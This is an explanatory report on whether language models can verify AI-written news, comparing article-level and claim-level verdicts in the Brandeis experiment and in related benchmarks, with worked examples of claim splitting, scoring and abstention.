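# Can language models verify their own generated news? Verdicts on whole articles and on single claims

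## Articles, claims and the ways a verdict can be wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write news articles and judge whether a news article is true. Researchers have been testing how far to rely on that judgement, particularly in self-verification, where a model judges text that it generated itself. A model can read a whole article and give a single answer, accurate or false, which is called an article-level verdict. Alternatively, someone can first split the article into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and ask the model about each one separately. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked language models for both kinds of verdict on the same machine-written stories.

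Judging whether an article is true is a different task from detecting whether a machine wrote it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the detector Pangram flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles, published online by American newspapers in the summer of 2025, as partly or fully AI-generated. Pangram does not check accuracy, so the study needed a separate factuality analysis, which found that flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain made-up claims than those labelled human-written. Despite this strong association, authorship does not determine whether an article is true. Experiments often blur the two questions by asking people to sort texts into "real" and "fake". *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) objects that this treats a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation.

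### A match report, taken apart

Here is an invented report on the 2024 Australian Open women's singles final:

> Aryna Sabalenka beat Zheng Qinwen 6–3, 6–2 to win the Australian Open women's singles title. The final took place at Rod Laver Arena on January 20, 2024. The Belarusian played magnificent tennis from the first ball to the last. It was her second title in Melbourne, and she did not lose a set all tournament. Her opponent was the second Chinese woman to reach a major singles final.

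The date is wrong. Sabalenka won the final on January 27, and the other facts are right. (Yao and colleagues planted the same wrong date in one of the prompts from which their models wrote stories.) One reasonable way to split the report gives eight claims:

| Words in the report | Claim that can stand alone | What the rewriting adds | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabalenka beat Zheng | Aryna Sabalenka beat Zheng Qinwen in the 2024 Australian Open women's singles final. | year, match | yes |
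| 6–3, 6–2 | The score in the 2024 Australian Open women's singles final was 6–3, 6–2. | year, match | yes |
| at Rod Laver Arena | The 2024 Australian Open women's singles final took place at Rod Laver Arena. | year, tournament | yes |
| on January 20, 2024 | The 2024 Australian Open women's singles final took place on January 20, 2024. | tournament | no |
| The Belarusian | Aryna Sabalenka is Belarusian. | name | yes |
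| her second title in Melbourne | Aryna Sabalenka won her second Australian Open singles title in 2024. | name, year, tournament, "singles" | yes |
| did not lose a set | Aryna Sabalenka did not lose a set in the singles at the 2024 Australian Open. | name, event, year | yes |
| Her opponent was the second Chinese woman | Zheng Qinwen was the second Chinese woman to reach a major singles final. | name | yes |

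The description of the tennis as magnificent is left out because no evidence could show it to be true or false. Yao and colleagues likewise excluded "Sabalenka had a great match".

The rewriting in the second column is called decontextualisation. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines it as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can interpret it without the surrounding text, while the conditions under which it is true stay the same. The word "singles" matters because Sabalenka had also won the women's doubles in Melbourne in 2021, so a checker who saw only "her second title in Melbourne" could fairly call it false. The definition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the answer implies "no", but the rewritten sentence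 need not preserve that implication.

### Decompose-then-verify

Splitting a text into claims, checking each one and combining the results is called decompose-then-verify. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides this procedure into smaller steps. The system splits the text into sentences and the sentences into claims, then rewrites any claim that can't be checked on its own. In "It does not have a king", for example, "It" becomes "Canada". A filter then sets aside opinions, questions and statements too obvious to need checking. For each remaining claim, the system gathers evidence, compares each piece with the claim, and labels the claim true, false or lacking enough evidence.

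Gathering evidence usually means retrieval, which gives the model search results to use when it judges a claim. A checker can skip this step and rely on what the model learned in training. Retrieval fails fairly often. Wang and colleagues studied 661 claims worth checking from ChatGPT answers. For a third of them, human annotators could not reach a decision from the automatically collected evidence and had to search by hand.

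Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the method with *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, had annotators split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. They judged these statements rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, which held 4.4 pieces of information on average, combined supported and unsupported ones. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. They acknowledge that others had split texts for checking before them.

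FActScore could leave pronouns in place because it compared each claim with the Wikipedia article on one known person. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) used Google Search, which works poorly for a claim like "Her opponent was the second Chinese woman." SAFE therefore kept FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged but added steps to replace vague references and discard irrelevant claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that it discarded 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the discarded claims were relevant.

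Their own method, VeriScore, reads the neighbouring sentences while it extracts claims, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It keeps only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. But its claims are longer, and Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that when several details share a claim, one wrong year makes the whole claim count as unsupported. VeriScore might well turn the second sentence of the match report into one claim containing both the arena and the date, and the correct arena would then get no credit. TriQua avoids this by scoring the core statement and each detail separately.

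### Why claims resist being lifted out

In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues found newswire sentences substantially harder to decontextualise (rewrite so that they make sense on their own) than encyclopedia sentences, and they used Wikipedia for their data. Even there, annotators judged that roughly one sentence in ten could not be decontextualised with small edits.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity occurs when a word or phrase could refer to several things. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and when the author was writing. Structural ambiguity occurs when the grammar allows several readings. The claim that AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company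 B" could mean that it advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each.

In a related case, which looks familiar from news writing, John emphasised the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, which would be a further fact to check, or the reporter may have added that thought, in which case it is only a comment.

Their extraction method, Claimify, has a language model look for both kinds of ambiguity before it splits a sentence into claims. If the model judges that readers with the same context would probably agree on one reading, it writes that reading out. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking claims the author never made, but errors in discarded sentences go unchecked.

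Even after a sentence has been interpreted correctly, someone has to decide how much context to add to the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Although the claim looks complete, a search could show that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare, and the checker would then call a true statement false. They propose comparing the verdict on the claim with the verdict on a version that includes all the available context. If the verdicts differ, the missing context does harm.

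Adding too much context to a claim can also make the verdict wrong. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim about Ann Jansson, whose name needs "the Swedish footballer" after it to pick out the right person. If the claim also gives her birthdate and club, many documents that support the original no longer support the longer version. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, note that an incorrect addition can hide a correct claim. On one fixed set of biographies, they measured an average FActScore of 33% for bare claims and 46% for the same claims after decontextualisation.

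The date is the detail in the match report most likely to make other claims false. Yao and colleagues added time, place and participants to claims about events wherever the article made them clear. The claims about the winner, the score and the arena would then each end with "on January 20, 2024", and the wrong date would make all three false. Their published examples include one such claim, that Zheng plays her first Grand Slam final on January 20.

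### From eight answers to one

Someone who has checked all eight claims still has to say something about the article. Under the strict rule, an article counts as accurate only if every claim in it is true, so the match report is false. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, apply the same rule one level down, where a claim counts as supported only if a document supports every atomic fact in it. The obvious alternative is the share of claims that are true:

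share of true claims = number of true claims ÷ number of claims

FActScore is a share of this type, but it counts claims supported by Wikipedia rather than claims that are true. The match report gets 7/8, or 87.5%. Most readers would probably accept both "false" and "nearly all correct" as descriptions of the report. An editor deciding whether to print it unchanged needs the strict rule, while someone comparing two drafts needs the share. Min and colleagues illustrate the need for the share with two texts, one at 66.7% and the other at 10%; both are false under the strict rule.

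The share has its own weaknesses. It depends on how the article is split into claims. If the wrong date is copied into the three neighbouring claims, the match report falls from 87.5% to 50%, although the article is unchanged. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can yield the further claim that California exists. The share also gives every claim equal weight. One of the prompts that Yao and colleagues used asked for a story about Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers, years after his death. Such a story could combine that one impossible event with nine correct facts about his career and score 90%, higher than a match report that gets the date wrong by a week.

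### Right, wrong and undecided

A verdict on an article or a claim can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a true item judged false, for example if the model denies that the final took place at Rod Laver Arena. A miss, or false negative, is a false item judged true, for example if the model accepts the date January 20. False alarms discredit sound reporting, while misses let errors through.

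Usage of "false positive" varies. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the proportion of real articles that a model predicts are fake, which matches the definition above. Other researchers treat "supported" as the positive result, so their false positive is a false claim judged supported. Wanner and colleagues appear to use the term this way when they warn that claims without context could lead to false positives. In this report, "false positive" always means a true item judged false.

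An article's label also depends on the rule for combining its claims. If a model calls the match report false, that verdict is correct under the strict rule but a false alarm under a rule that accepts any article with at least 80% true claims.

A model can also give no assessment, either because it declines to decide or because its answer contains no usable verdict. When asked about a rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, one model in the experiment by Yao and colleagues replied that it could not provide real-time information and recommended local event listings. This is neither a false alarm nor a miss. It may be the most sensible reply when no evidence exists, but the person who asked still has to do the checking.

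The last outcome is a correct verdict with a wrong rationale, the model's stated reason. Suppose the model calls the match report false on the grounds that Zheng won. A tally of verdicts would count this as a success, but an editor who followed the explanation would leave the wrong date in place and add a second error by changing the winner. Yao and colleagues therefore graded rationales separately from verdicts, but their category of wrong assessments combines false alarms and misses.

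Undecided cases also make "accuracy" ambiguous. Take 100 claims and two checkers:

| | Right | Wrong | No assessment | Accuracy over all items | Accuracy over answered items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious checker | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% | 90% |
| Bold checker | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

The cautious checker is better if leaving claims undecided does little harm, for example because a person handles those 40 claims anyway. The bold checker settles more claims correctly but makes four times as many errors. If only one of the two percentages is quoted, the ranking depends on which one it is.

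The same arithmetic affects published scores for writing as well as for checking. Min and colleagues calculate FActScore only over the prompts a model responded to, which gives ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Their full breakdown includes the 14.2% of cases in which ChatGPT abstained, which lowers the supported share to 50.0%.

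## The Brandeis experiment: verdicts on whole articles

Yao, Sun and Xue, all at Brandeis University in Massachusetts, tested whether language models can fact-check news that they or other models have written. In their experiment, published in March 2025, GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote 92 news stories. Both models then judged the stories, as did OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, which had written none of them.

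### Stories built around an error

Yao and colleagues planted an error in the prompt for every story. The error could be about the event itself, its time, its place or the people involved. Three of their examples show how much the difficulty varies.

Kobe Bryant died in January 2020, so a model that knows this can reject the story about his return to the Lakers without knowing anything about the current season. Another prompt asked for a story about a volcano in Massachusetts, and general knowledge is again enough to reject it, because the state has no active volcanoes. The story about Aryna Sabalenka's victory at the Australian Open is much harder to reject, because the match took place and only the date is wrong. The date given, January 20, 2024, was a Saturday, the usual day for the women's final, but it fell in the middle of the tournament. To catch the error, a model has to remember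 the date of the final, or at least when the tournament began.

Planting the errors saved the researchers a lot of work. One false claim makes an article false under the strict rule, so they knew the correct verdict on every article in advance. But a model writing a news story from a one-line prompt has to add details, and some of those may also be false. An evaluator could reject the Sabalenka story because of an invented quotation, miss the planted error in the date, and still be credited with a correct verdict.

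Planted errors also differ from the errors that models make unprompted. GPT-4o had presumably learned that Bryant was dead, and wrote about his comeback because the prompt asked for it. A model that gets a date wrong because it learned the wrong date will probably accept that date again when it checks its own article. In this respect, the experiment is likely to be easier than catching the errors a model makes unprompted.

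### How the models judged the articles

The prompt for the article-level verdict included a date and an instruction to answer concisely. The date matters because without it a model can't determine whether a reported event is in the past or how much might have happened since its training data ended.

Asking for a concise answer may have made the task harder. Unlike later "reasoning" models, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GLM-4 do not work through a problem at length before they answer. To check an article detail by detail, they have to write the details down in the answer, and a short answer leaves little room for that. Yao and colleagues did not compare short answers with longer ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

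GPT-4o's verdicts on the 47 articles it had written itself were as follows:

| Verdict | Articles | Share of 47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (judged false) | 36 | 77% |
| Wrong (judged accurate) | 9 | 19% |
| No assessment | 2 | 4% |

If the two undecided articles are left out, GPT-4o was right on 36 of 45, or 80%.

GPT-4-turbo declined to decide more often than GPT-4o, but that does not necessarily make it the worse checker. If a newsroom used GPT-4o, printed only the articles it called accurate and sent the rest to an editor, it would print 9 of the 47 false articles, while the two undecided ones would only take up the editor's time.

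Most of GPT-4o's failures were misses, which are the worse kind for that newsroom. A later model, GPT-5.2, had quite different results on single claims in *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for fake news detection. When given evidence, it called 83% of false claims fake, and nearly all of the remaining cases were due to caution. The evidence may explain much of the difference, since GPT-4o judged its articles without any.

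### Dead celebrities and recent surprises

The models did well on stories about well-known people but had more trouble with unlikely, supposedly recent events. Yao and colleagues do not break the article verdicts down by type of story, so this observation is based on examples rather than a measured difference.

This is what one would expect of a checker that works from memory, though. The training data contain a lot about a famous person's life, and some facts, such as a death, rule out whole classes of later stories. But unlikely events do happen, and if one happened after the training data end, the model has no record of it, so the lack of a record is not evidence either way. The model can go by plausibility, which will lead it to reject some true stories, or it can accept what it reads or decline to answer.

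Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, describe the same difficulty in much newer models. They study systems that search the news to forecast outcomes such as stock prices and election results, and they tested whether the underlying models could recognise a fake article among the search results. They showed each model one passage at a time, with a date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The models, which could not search, flagged almost all the fabricated articles but also nearly half of the genuine passages. Zhang and Stadie conclude that new real events and invented ones look alike to a model that can't check them.

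When Zhang and Stadie gave the model five passages and told it that exactly one was fabricated, it picked the right one in 94% of cases. So the models could often rank passages by how suspicious they were, but they lacked a good threshold for calling one fabricated, which a verdict on a single article requires.

### A test without true articles

None of the 92 articles in the Brandeis experiment was wholly true, which is the most serious limit on what the article results can show. A program that always answered "false" would score 100%, higher than all three models.

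Because the experiment included no true articles, every wrong article-level verdict was a miss, and false alarms could not occur. GPT-4o's 77% is therefore the share of false articles it caught. It does not show whether GPT-4o can tell false articles from true ones, because a model that tends to call any article false could also have scored 77%.

The figures from Zhang and Stadie show how badly a test of this type can mislead. Their material had one fabricated article for every four genuine passages. The last column below, which is calculated from their two rates, gives the share of all passages that each model would get right with that mix:

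| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Right over all passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 82% |
| Always answers "fabricated" | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Always answers "genuine" | 0% | 0% | 80% |

On the fabricated articles alone, GLM-5.3 Flash comes last and the other three models are perfect. Over all the passages, GLM-5.3 Flash comes first and is the only one of the four that does better than calling everything genuine, so a model can catch every fake and still be a poor judge of news. The percentages and the ranking both depend on the mix of passages. With equal numbers of fabricated and genuine passages, GLM-5.3 Flash would still lead, at 86% against 79% for GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 would overtake it if more than about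 73% of the passages were fabricated. None of these models wrote the articles they judged, so the figures don't measure self-verification.

The lack of true articles also makes it hard to compare GPT-4o's scores on whole articles and single claims, which is the comparison that makes the experiment interesting. The articles are all false, but the claims that Yao and colleagues took from the stories include true ones as well. A checker that answered "false" at random 80% of the time would score 80% on the articles and 50% on a set of claims of which half are true. It would seem better at judging whole articles, although it has no ability at either task. A gap between GPT-4o's two scores could arise in the same way.

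Adding a corrected version of each story would have largely fixed this. For the Sabalenka story, that version would change January 20 to January 27 and correct any other false details. A model that gives both versions the same verdict hasn't detected the error, so a model would get credit only for rejecting the original and accepting the corrected version. The Bryant story has no obvious corrected version, since nothing is left without the comeback, but a true story about his career could serve as a control.

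### How much 47 articles can tell

The sample is small. If the 47 articles were a random draw from all stories of this type, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's success rate would run from about 63% to 86%, so the model could miss anywhere from about a seventh to more than a third of false articles. Comparisons between evaluators are also unreliable unless the differences are large.

Yao and colleagues chose the prompts rather than drawing them at random, and the score depends on that choice. GPT-4o would probably have scored higher with more stories about dead basketball players and lower with more about finals on the wrong Saturday. No mix of prompts is the natural one, so the 77% score doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o would catch false news in general.

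The paper gives 47 articles by GPT-4o and 44 by GLM-4 in its text, but 47 and 45 in its table. The table's figures add up to the stated total of 92. A difference of one article would change a percentage for GLM-4's articles by about two points, and it does not affect GPT-4o's result on its own 47.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GLM-4 are 2024-generation models, so their scores don't show what models can do at the end of 2026. The gap in the design would still affect tests of newer models, because a newer model could also score 100% on the same 92 articles by rejecting everything.

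No known study has used models from 2025 or 2026 to repeat the comparison of article-level and claim-level verdicts on the same AI-written news, though several later studies cover parts of it.

The closest test on whole articles is in *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), where models judged fake articles they had written themselves alongside the factual articles the fakes were based on. The Brandeis experiment had no such true articles. The results are weak. GPT-5 scored 68.2, Claude 4 66.0 and Gemini 2.5 65.1, where chance is 50. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged articles that really are fake with the share of fakes that the model flags. If the score treats "fake" as the class to be found, a model that called everything fake would get 66.7 on an even mix, about the same as all three. One also cannot tell from a single F1 score whether a model's errors were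 mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Kaneko and colleagues did not ask about separate claims, so their test can't show whether splitting the articles would have helped.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims in AI-written answers to questions about politics and current events. Their checker, built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, could search the web. On about 300 claims that experts had labelled, it reached an F1 score of 0.69, averaged over true and false claims, and it tended to reject claims that the experts accepted. Wilde and colleagues also report whether each answer passes as a whole, which it does if the checker finds no false claim in it. No model judged the whole answers separately, so the claim verdicts can't be compared with independent verdicts on whole answers.

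*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* tries an approach between judging a whole article and judging single claims. One of its prompts shows the model a whole article and tells it to identify the checkable claims first, then judge only whether those are accurate. The model must reply with only a verdict, a credibility score and a one-sentence reason, so it never writes the claims down or gives a verdict on each. The articles are also not AI-written news. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) directly compares whole and split judgements, but its judge receives a reference text to compare with, which removes the main difficulty the Brandeis models faced.

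Newer models that work from memory still miss many small factual errors like the Sabalenka one. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 searched for errors in articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, with six worked examples in the prompt and no outside sources. It found 46% of the sentences that contained an error, and 42% of the sentences it flagged did contain one. Unlike in the Brandeis experiment, people wrote the articles, and the model had to identify the faulty sentence, which the Brandeis prompt did not require.

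## The Brandeis experiment: verdicts on single claims

Yao and colleagues also split their 92 stories into single claims and had the models judge them one at a time. Some of these claims are true, so this test can detect false alarms, which the article verdicts could not.

### Preparing the claims

The researchers extracted and decontextualised the claims by hand. This produced 1,337 claims, 697 from GPT-4o's stories and 640 from GLM-4's, or between 14 and 15 per story on average.

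Writing the claims by hand is slow, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely to be the model's own mistake. If a program left the word "singles" out of the claim about Sabalenka's second title, the model could fairly reject the claim, and the program's mistake would count against the model. A newsroom that wanted to check every story would have to automate this step, so its results would probably be somewhat worse.

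People also set the gold labels, the correct answers the researchers used to mark the models' verdicts. Each of GPT-4o's 697 claims is labelled true or false, with no option such as "impossible to settle". This disadvantages a model that works from memory, which has no way to detect, for example, that researchers made up a party in a small town. The model also gets no credit for declining to answer.

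By contrast, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, included a label for claims with too little evidence. Their benchmark contains 1,913 claims from AI-written answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Human annotators gave 29% of the claims that label, although they almost always had pages from vetted websites to consult. Niwa and colleagues also point out that the Brandeis researchers gave the models a fixed date but recorded none for the human labels. A claim about who is currently top of the tennis rankings could be true on the models' date and false when a person labelled it, although a claim about a finished match would be unaffected.

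### One answer or five

A language model writes by choosing one word, or part of a word, at a time from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable candidate, so a repeated question nearly always gets the same answer. At higher temperatures the answers vary.

Yao and colleagues had the model judge each claim once at temperature 0 and, in a separate procedure, five times, with the majority verdict counting. Voting evens out chance variation between answers, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. GPT-4o's results below come from the runs at temperature 0, except where the comparison of states and events uses the majority verdicts.

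### Articles against claims

Here are GPT-4o's verdicts on its own 47 articles and on the 697 claims from them:

| | Articles | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 36 (77%) | 349 (50%) |
| Wrong | 9 (19%) | 33 (5%) |
| No assessment | 2 (4%) | 315 (45%) |
| Correct, of those answered | 80% | 91% |

Whether GPT-4o did better on articles or on claims depends on how undecided items are counted, as with the cautious and the bold checker in the first section. If they count as failures, it judged 77% of articles and 50% of claims correctly. If they are left out, it judged 80% of articles and 91% of claims correctly.

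Most users would want something in between. Suppose a wrong verdict costs one point and an undecided item costs *c* points. The average cost is then:

- articles: 0.19 + 0.04*c*
- claims: 0.05 + 0.45*c*

The two are equal when *c* is about 0.35, so GPT-4o's claim verdicts are better if leaving an item open does less than about a third of the harm of a wrong verdict. Otherwise, its article verdicts are better. A fact-checking desk with time to look things up might well put *c* below a third, while someone who wants a quick answer about a story would probably put it higher.

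Even this calculation treats an article and a claim as equal units, which they aren't. GPT-4o got 0.7 claims wrong per story and left 6.7 undecided. An editor would therefore have to look up about seven claims in every story, which is a lot of work, but would know which ones to check, whereas a verdict on the whole article doesn't identify them.

GPT-4o declined to judge 45% of the claims but only 4% of the articles, perhaps partly because an article offers many chances to detect an error. GPT-4o's stories contain 11 false claims each on average, and detecting one of them is enough to reject the story. A single claim, such as one about the queue outside a party in Watertown, offers only one chance, and the model is unlikely to have learned anything that would help it judge that claim.

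Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) also found a high rate of abstention in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They tested GPT-4o without search on 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that fact-checking organisations had examined. It gave no verdict on 43% of them. The reported accuracy of 73.3% must refer to the claims it answered, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. Over all the claims, GPT-4o was right on about 42%.

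The number of claims also makes the Brandeis result look more precise than it is. Verdicts on claims from the same story tend to agree, since a model that remembers Kobe Bryant's death can reject every claim about his comeback. If verdicts within a story had a correlation of 0.3, the 697 claims would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 50% would be about eight percentage points rather than four.

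### True claims and false claims

The overall claim score combines two very different results:

| | True claims (165) | False claims (532) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 143 (87%) | 206 (39%) |
| Wrong | 4 false alarms (2%) | 29 misses (5%) |
| No assessment | 18 (11%) | 297 (56%) |
| Correct, of those answered | 97% | 88% |

GPT-4o called 39% of the false claims false but only 2% of the true claims, so its verdicts depended on whether the claims were true. The verdicts on whole articles could not show whether it was simply inclined to call things false.

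Yao and colleagues conclude that the models verify true claims better than false ones. For GPT-4o, nearly all the difference comes from abstentions. It seldom accepted false claims, but it left more than half of them undecided.

An editor who doesn't know which claims are true needs to know how often each verdict is right. GPT-4o's "false" verdicts were more reliable than its "true" verdicts. It called 210 claims false and was right about 206 of them, or 98%. It called 172 claims true and was right about 143, or 83%.

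The split also allows a fairer comparison with the articles, all of which were false. GPT-4o correctly judged 77% of the articles and 39% of the false claims. Of those it answered, it correctly judged 80% of the articles and 88% of the false claims. The ranking still reverses when abstentions are excluded, so the true claims did not cause the reversal, although they widened the gap among answered items.

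### If most of the claims had been true

About three-quarters of GPT-4o's claims were false. One planted error can make several claims in a story false, because any claim about an event that never happened is false, and so is any claim given the wrong date during decontextualisation. An ordinary news article with a mistake in it is more like the match report in the first section, where seven of the eight claims are true.

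GPT-4o's overall score depends heavily on this mix. If *t* is the share of claims that are true, and its success rates on true and false claims stay the same, then:

overall score = 86.7% × *t* + 38.7% × (1 − *t*)

| Share of claims that are true | Correct, of all | No assessment | Correct, of those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% (the actual mix) | 50% | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 63% | 33% | 94% |
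| 80% | 77% | 20% | 96% |
| 90% | 82% | 15% | 97% |

If 80% of the claims were true, GPT-4o would score 77%, the same as on the articles. Article verdicts would no longer appear more accurate over all items, even though the model's ability to judge claims would not have changed.

The higher score would also be less useful than it looks. In a story with 20 claims, two of them false, GPT-4o would on average confirm about 16 of the 18 true claims, which accounts for nearly all of its score. Of the two false claims, it would on average catch 0.8, leave 1.1 undecided and accept 0.1. For finding errors in a story, the more useful figure is the 39% for false claims, which doesn't change with the proportion of true and false claims.

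In practice, the two success rates would probably change too. Many of the false claims in the experiment describe events that are impossible or that nobody has heard of. A mostly true story is more likely to contain one wrong detail among correct ones, such as the wrong Saturday for Sabalenka's final. GPT-4o might abstain less often on such a claim, since it has information about the tournament, but it might also accept the wrong date more often.

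### Local and national news

The models did much worse on local stories. Yao and colleagues report an error rate of 79.6% on claims from local news and 38.9% on claims from national news. They count abstentions as errors, along with correct verdicts supported by a wrong reason, so the figures don't mean the models were mistaken about four local claims in five. When GPT-4o judged its own claims, it abstained almost ten times as often as it gave a wrong verdict, and abstentions probably make up most of the errors on local and national news too.

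The difference matters to a local newspaper whatever its cause, because someone still has to check the claims that the model can't. But the local setting may not be what makes a claim hard to verify. A made-up story about a celebrity is likely to include true background, such as the teams a player was on, while a made-up story about a small-town party may be almost entirely invented. Local claims may be harder partly because more of them are false. Comparing true local claims with true national ones, and false local claims with false national ones, would separate the two effects.

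### Lasting states and events

Yao and colleagues also found the models better at judging static claims than dynamic ones. A static claim describes a lasting state, such as Sabalenka being Belarusian, while a dynamic claim describes an event, such as her winning a match on a certain day. Static claims are probably easier because texts written over many years repeat them, while most reports of an event appear within a few days.

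For GPT-4o's verdicts on its own claims, however, the result depends on the procedure:

| | States left undecided | Events left undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of five answers | 16% | 55% |
| One answer at temperature 0 | 47% | 45% |

At temperature 0, GPT-4o left events and states undecided at practically the same rate. With voting, the rate for states fell by two-thirds and the rate for events changed moderately, so GPT-4o left events undecided more than three times as often as states.

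Voting alone should not have such a large effect. If a model declined each time with a probability of 47%, at least three of its five answers would still be refusals in 44% of cases. The way answers begin may explain the difference. At temperature 0 the model always starts with the most probable words. If these are a standard disclaimer about its limited knowledge, a refusal may follow even though most of the possible answers contain a verdict. Sampling five answers would let the model avoid that opening some of the time. The published percentages are not enough to tell whether this happened, and the number of states may also be small enough for chance to play a part.

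Results for other models give the finding some indirect support. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested how well models separate true from false claims using only what they learned in training. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model rates a random false claim as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. GPT-4.1 scored 99.5 on claims that placed a city in a country, but 76.7 on real-world claims collected by fact-checkers. A city's location almost never changes, but claims about it are also far simpler than most political claims, so the gap can't be attributed only to the difference between states and events.

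### Does the training data explain the pattern?

Yao and colleagues hypothesize that all of these differences arise because national news, static information and true claims are better represented in the training data than local news, events and false claims. They did not test this.

This explanation is plausible for local news, which fewer outlets cover, but it only partly explains the verdicts on true and false claims. To confirm a true claim, a model needs to have learned something that matches it, while rejecting a false one requires something that conflicts with it, such as the real date of the final. Many invented claims have no such conflicting fact. For example, newspapers don't report that there was no party in Watertown last Saturday, so adding more newspapers to the training data would not help much.

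If the hypothesis is right that accuracy depends on exposure in training, models should do worse on claims from after their training cutoff, the date at which their training data end. Saju and colleagues found the opposite. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6% on claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% on later ones, and GPT-3.5's rose from 66.1% to 79.8%.

The date of a claim is a poor guide to what a model has seen, so this evidence against the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. Saju and colleagues note that a new claim may concern an old event, and that OpenAI may have trained its models further after the official cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from late 2025 and found that models could often check them with facts available before the models' cutoffs. Models can also judge a claim by how plausible it sounds. If fact-checkers mostly pick out false claims, a model that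 rejects whatever sounds like a rumour will do well on claims from any year.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on 240 AI-written false claims about events after its training cutoff. The model also had to name the basis for each verdict. It named general knowledge for 122 claims, no reliable basis for 108, and a specific fact from training for only one. For example, a model can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people without having read about a particular meeting of the organisation. The model's stated reasons may be inaccurate, but they suggest that about half of these claims did not really test knowledge of recent events.

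Other evidence is more favourable to the hypothesis. *FutureBench* (2026) showed models passages that contained a false answer to a question and recorded how often they adopted it. With the basic prompt, every model tested on events from both before and after its cutoff adopted false answers less often for the earlier events. In this test, prior knowledge did help models resist a false text.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared well-known and obscure subjects by dividing claims into five groups according to how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. One of their methods measures the probability a small model assigns to the wording of a claim. It worked better for popular subjects and failed for the most obscure, as the hypothesis predicts. But asking the model for a verdict in words, which is closer to what Yao and colleagues did, had its greatest advantage over other methods on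 the most obscure subjects.

A direct test would need a model with public training data, unlike GPT-4o. Researchers could count how many training documents mention each claim's subject. They could then take claims whose subjects are mentioned equally often and compare local claims with national ones, states of affairs with events, and true claims with false ones. If the differences disappeared, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. If false claims remained harder to judge, the lack of conflicting facts would be the more likely cause.

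### Newer models without search

Several later studies have asked models to judge single claims from memory. The Japanese benchmark is the closest match to the Brandeis test because its claims also come from AI-written text. Niwa and colleagues had models label each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, and scored the models by F1 averaged over the three labels. Random guessing would score 0.31. From memory, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. When the researchers supplied the passage that settled the claim, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.75, so a good part of the models' difficulty seems to come from a lack of knowledge. The benchmark does not test self-verification, because other models wrote the answers the claims came from.

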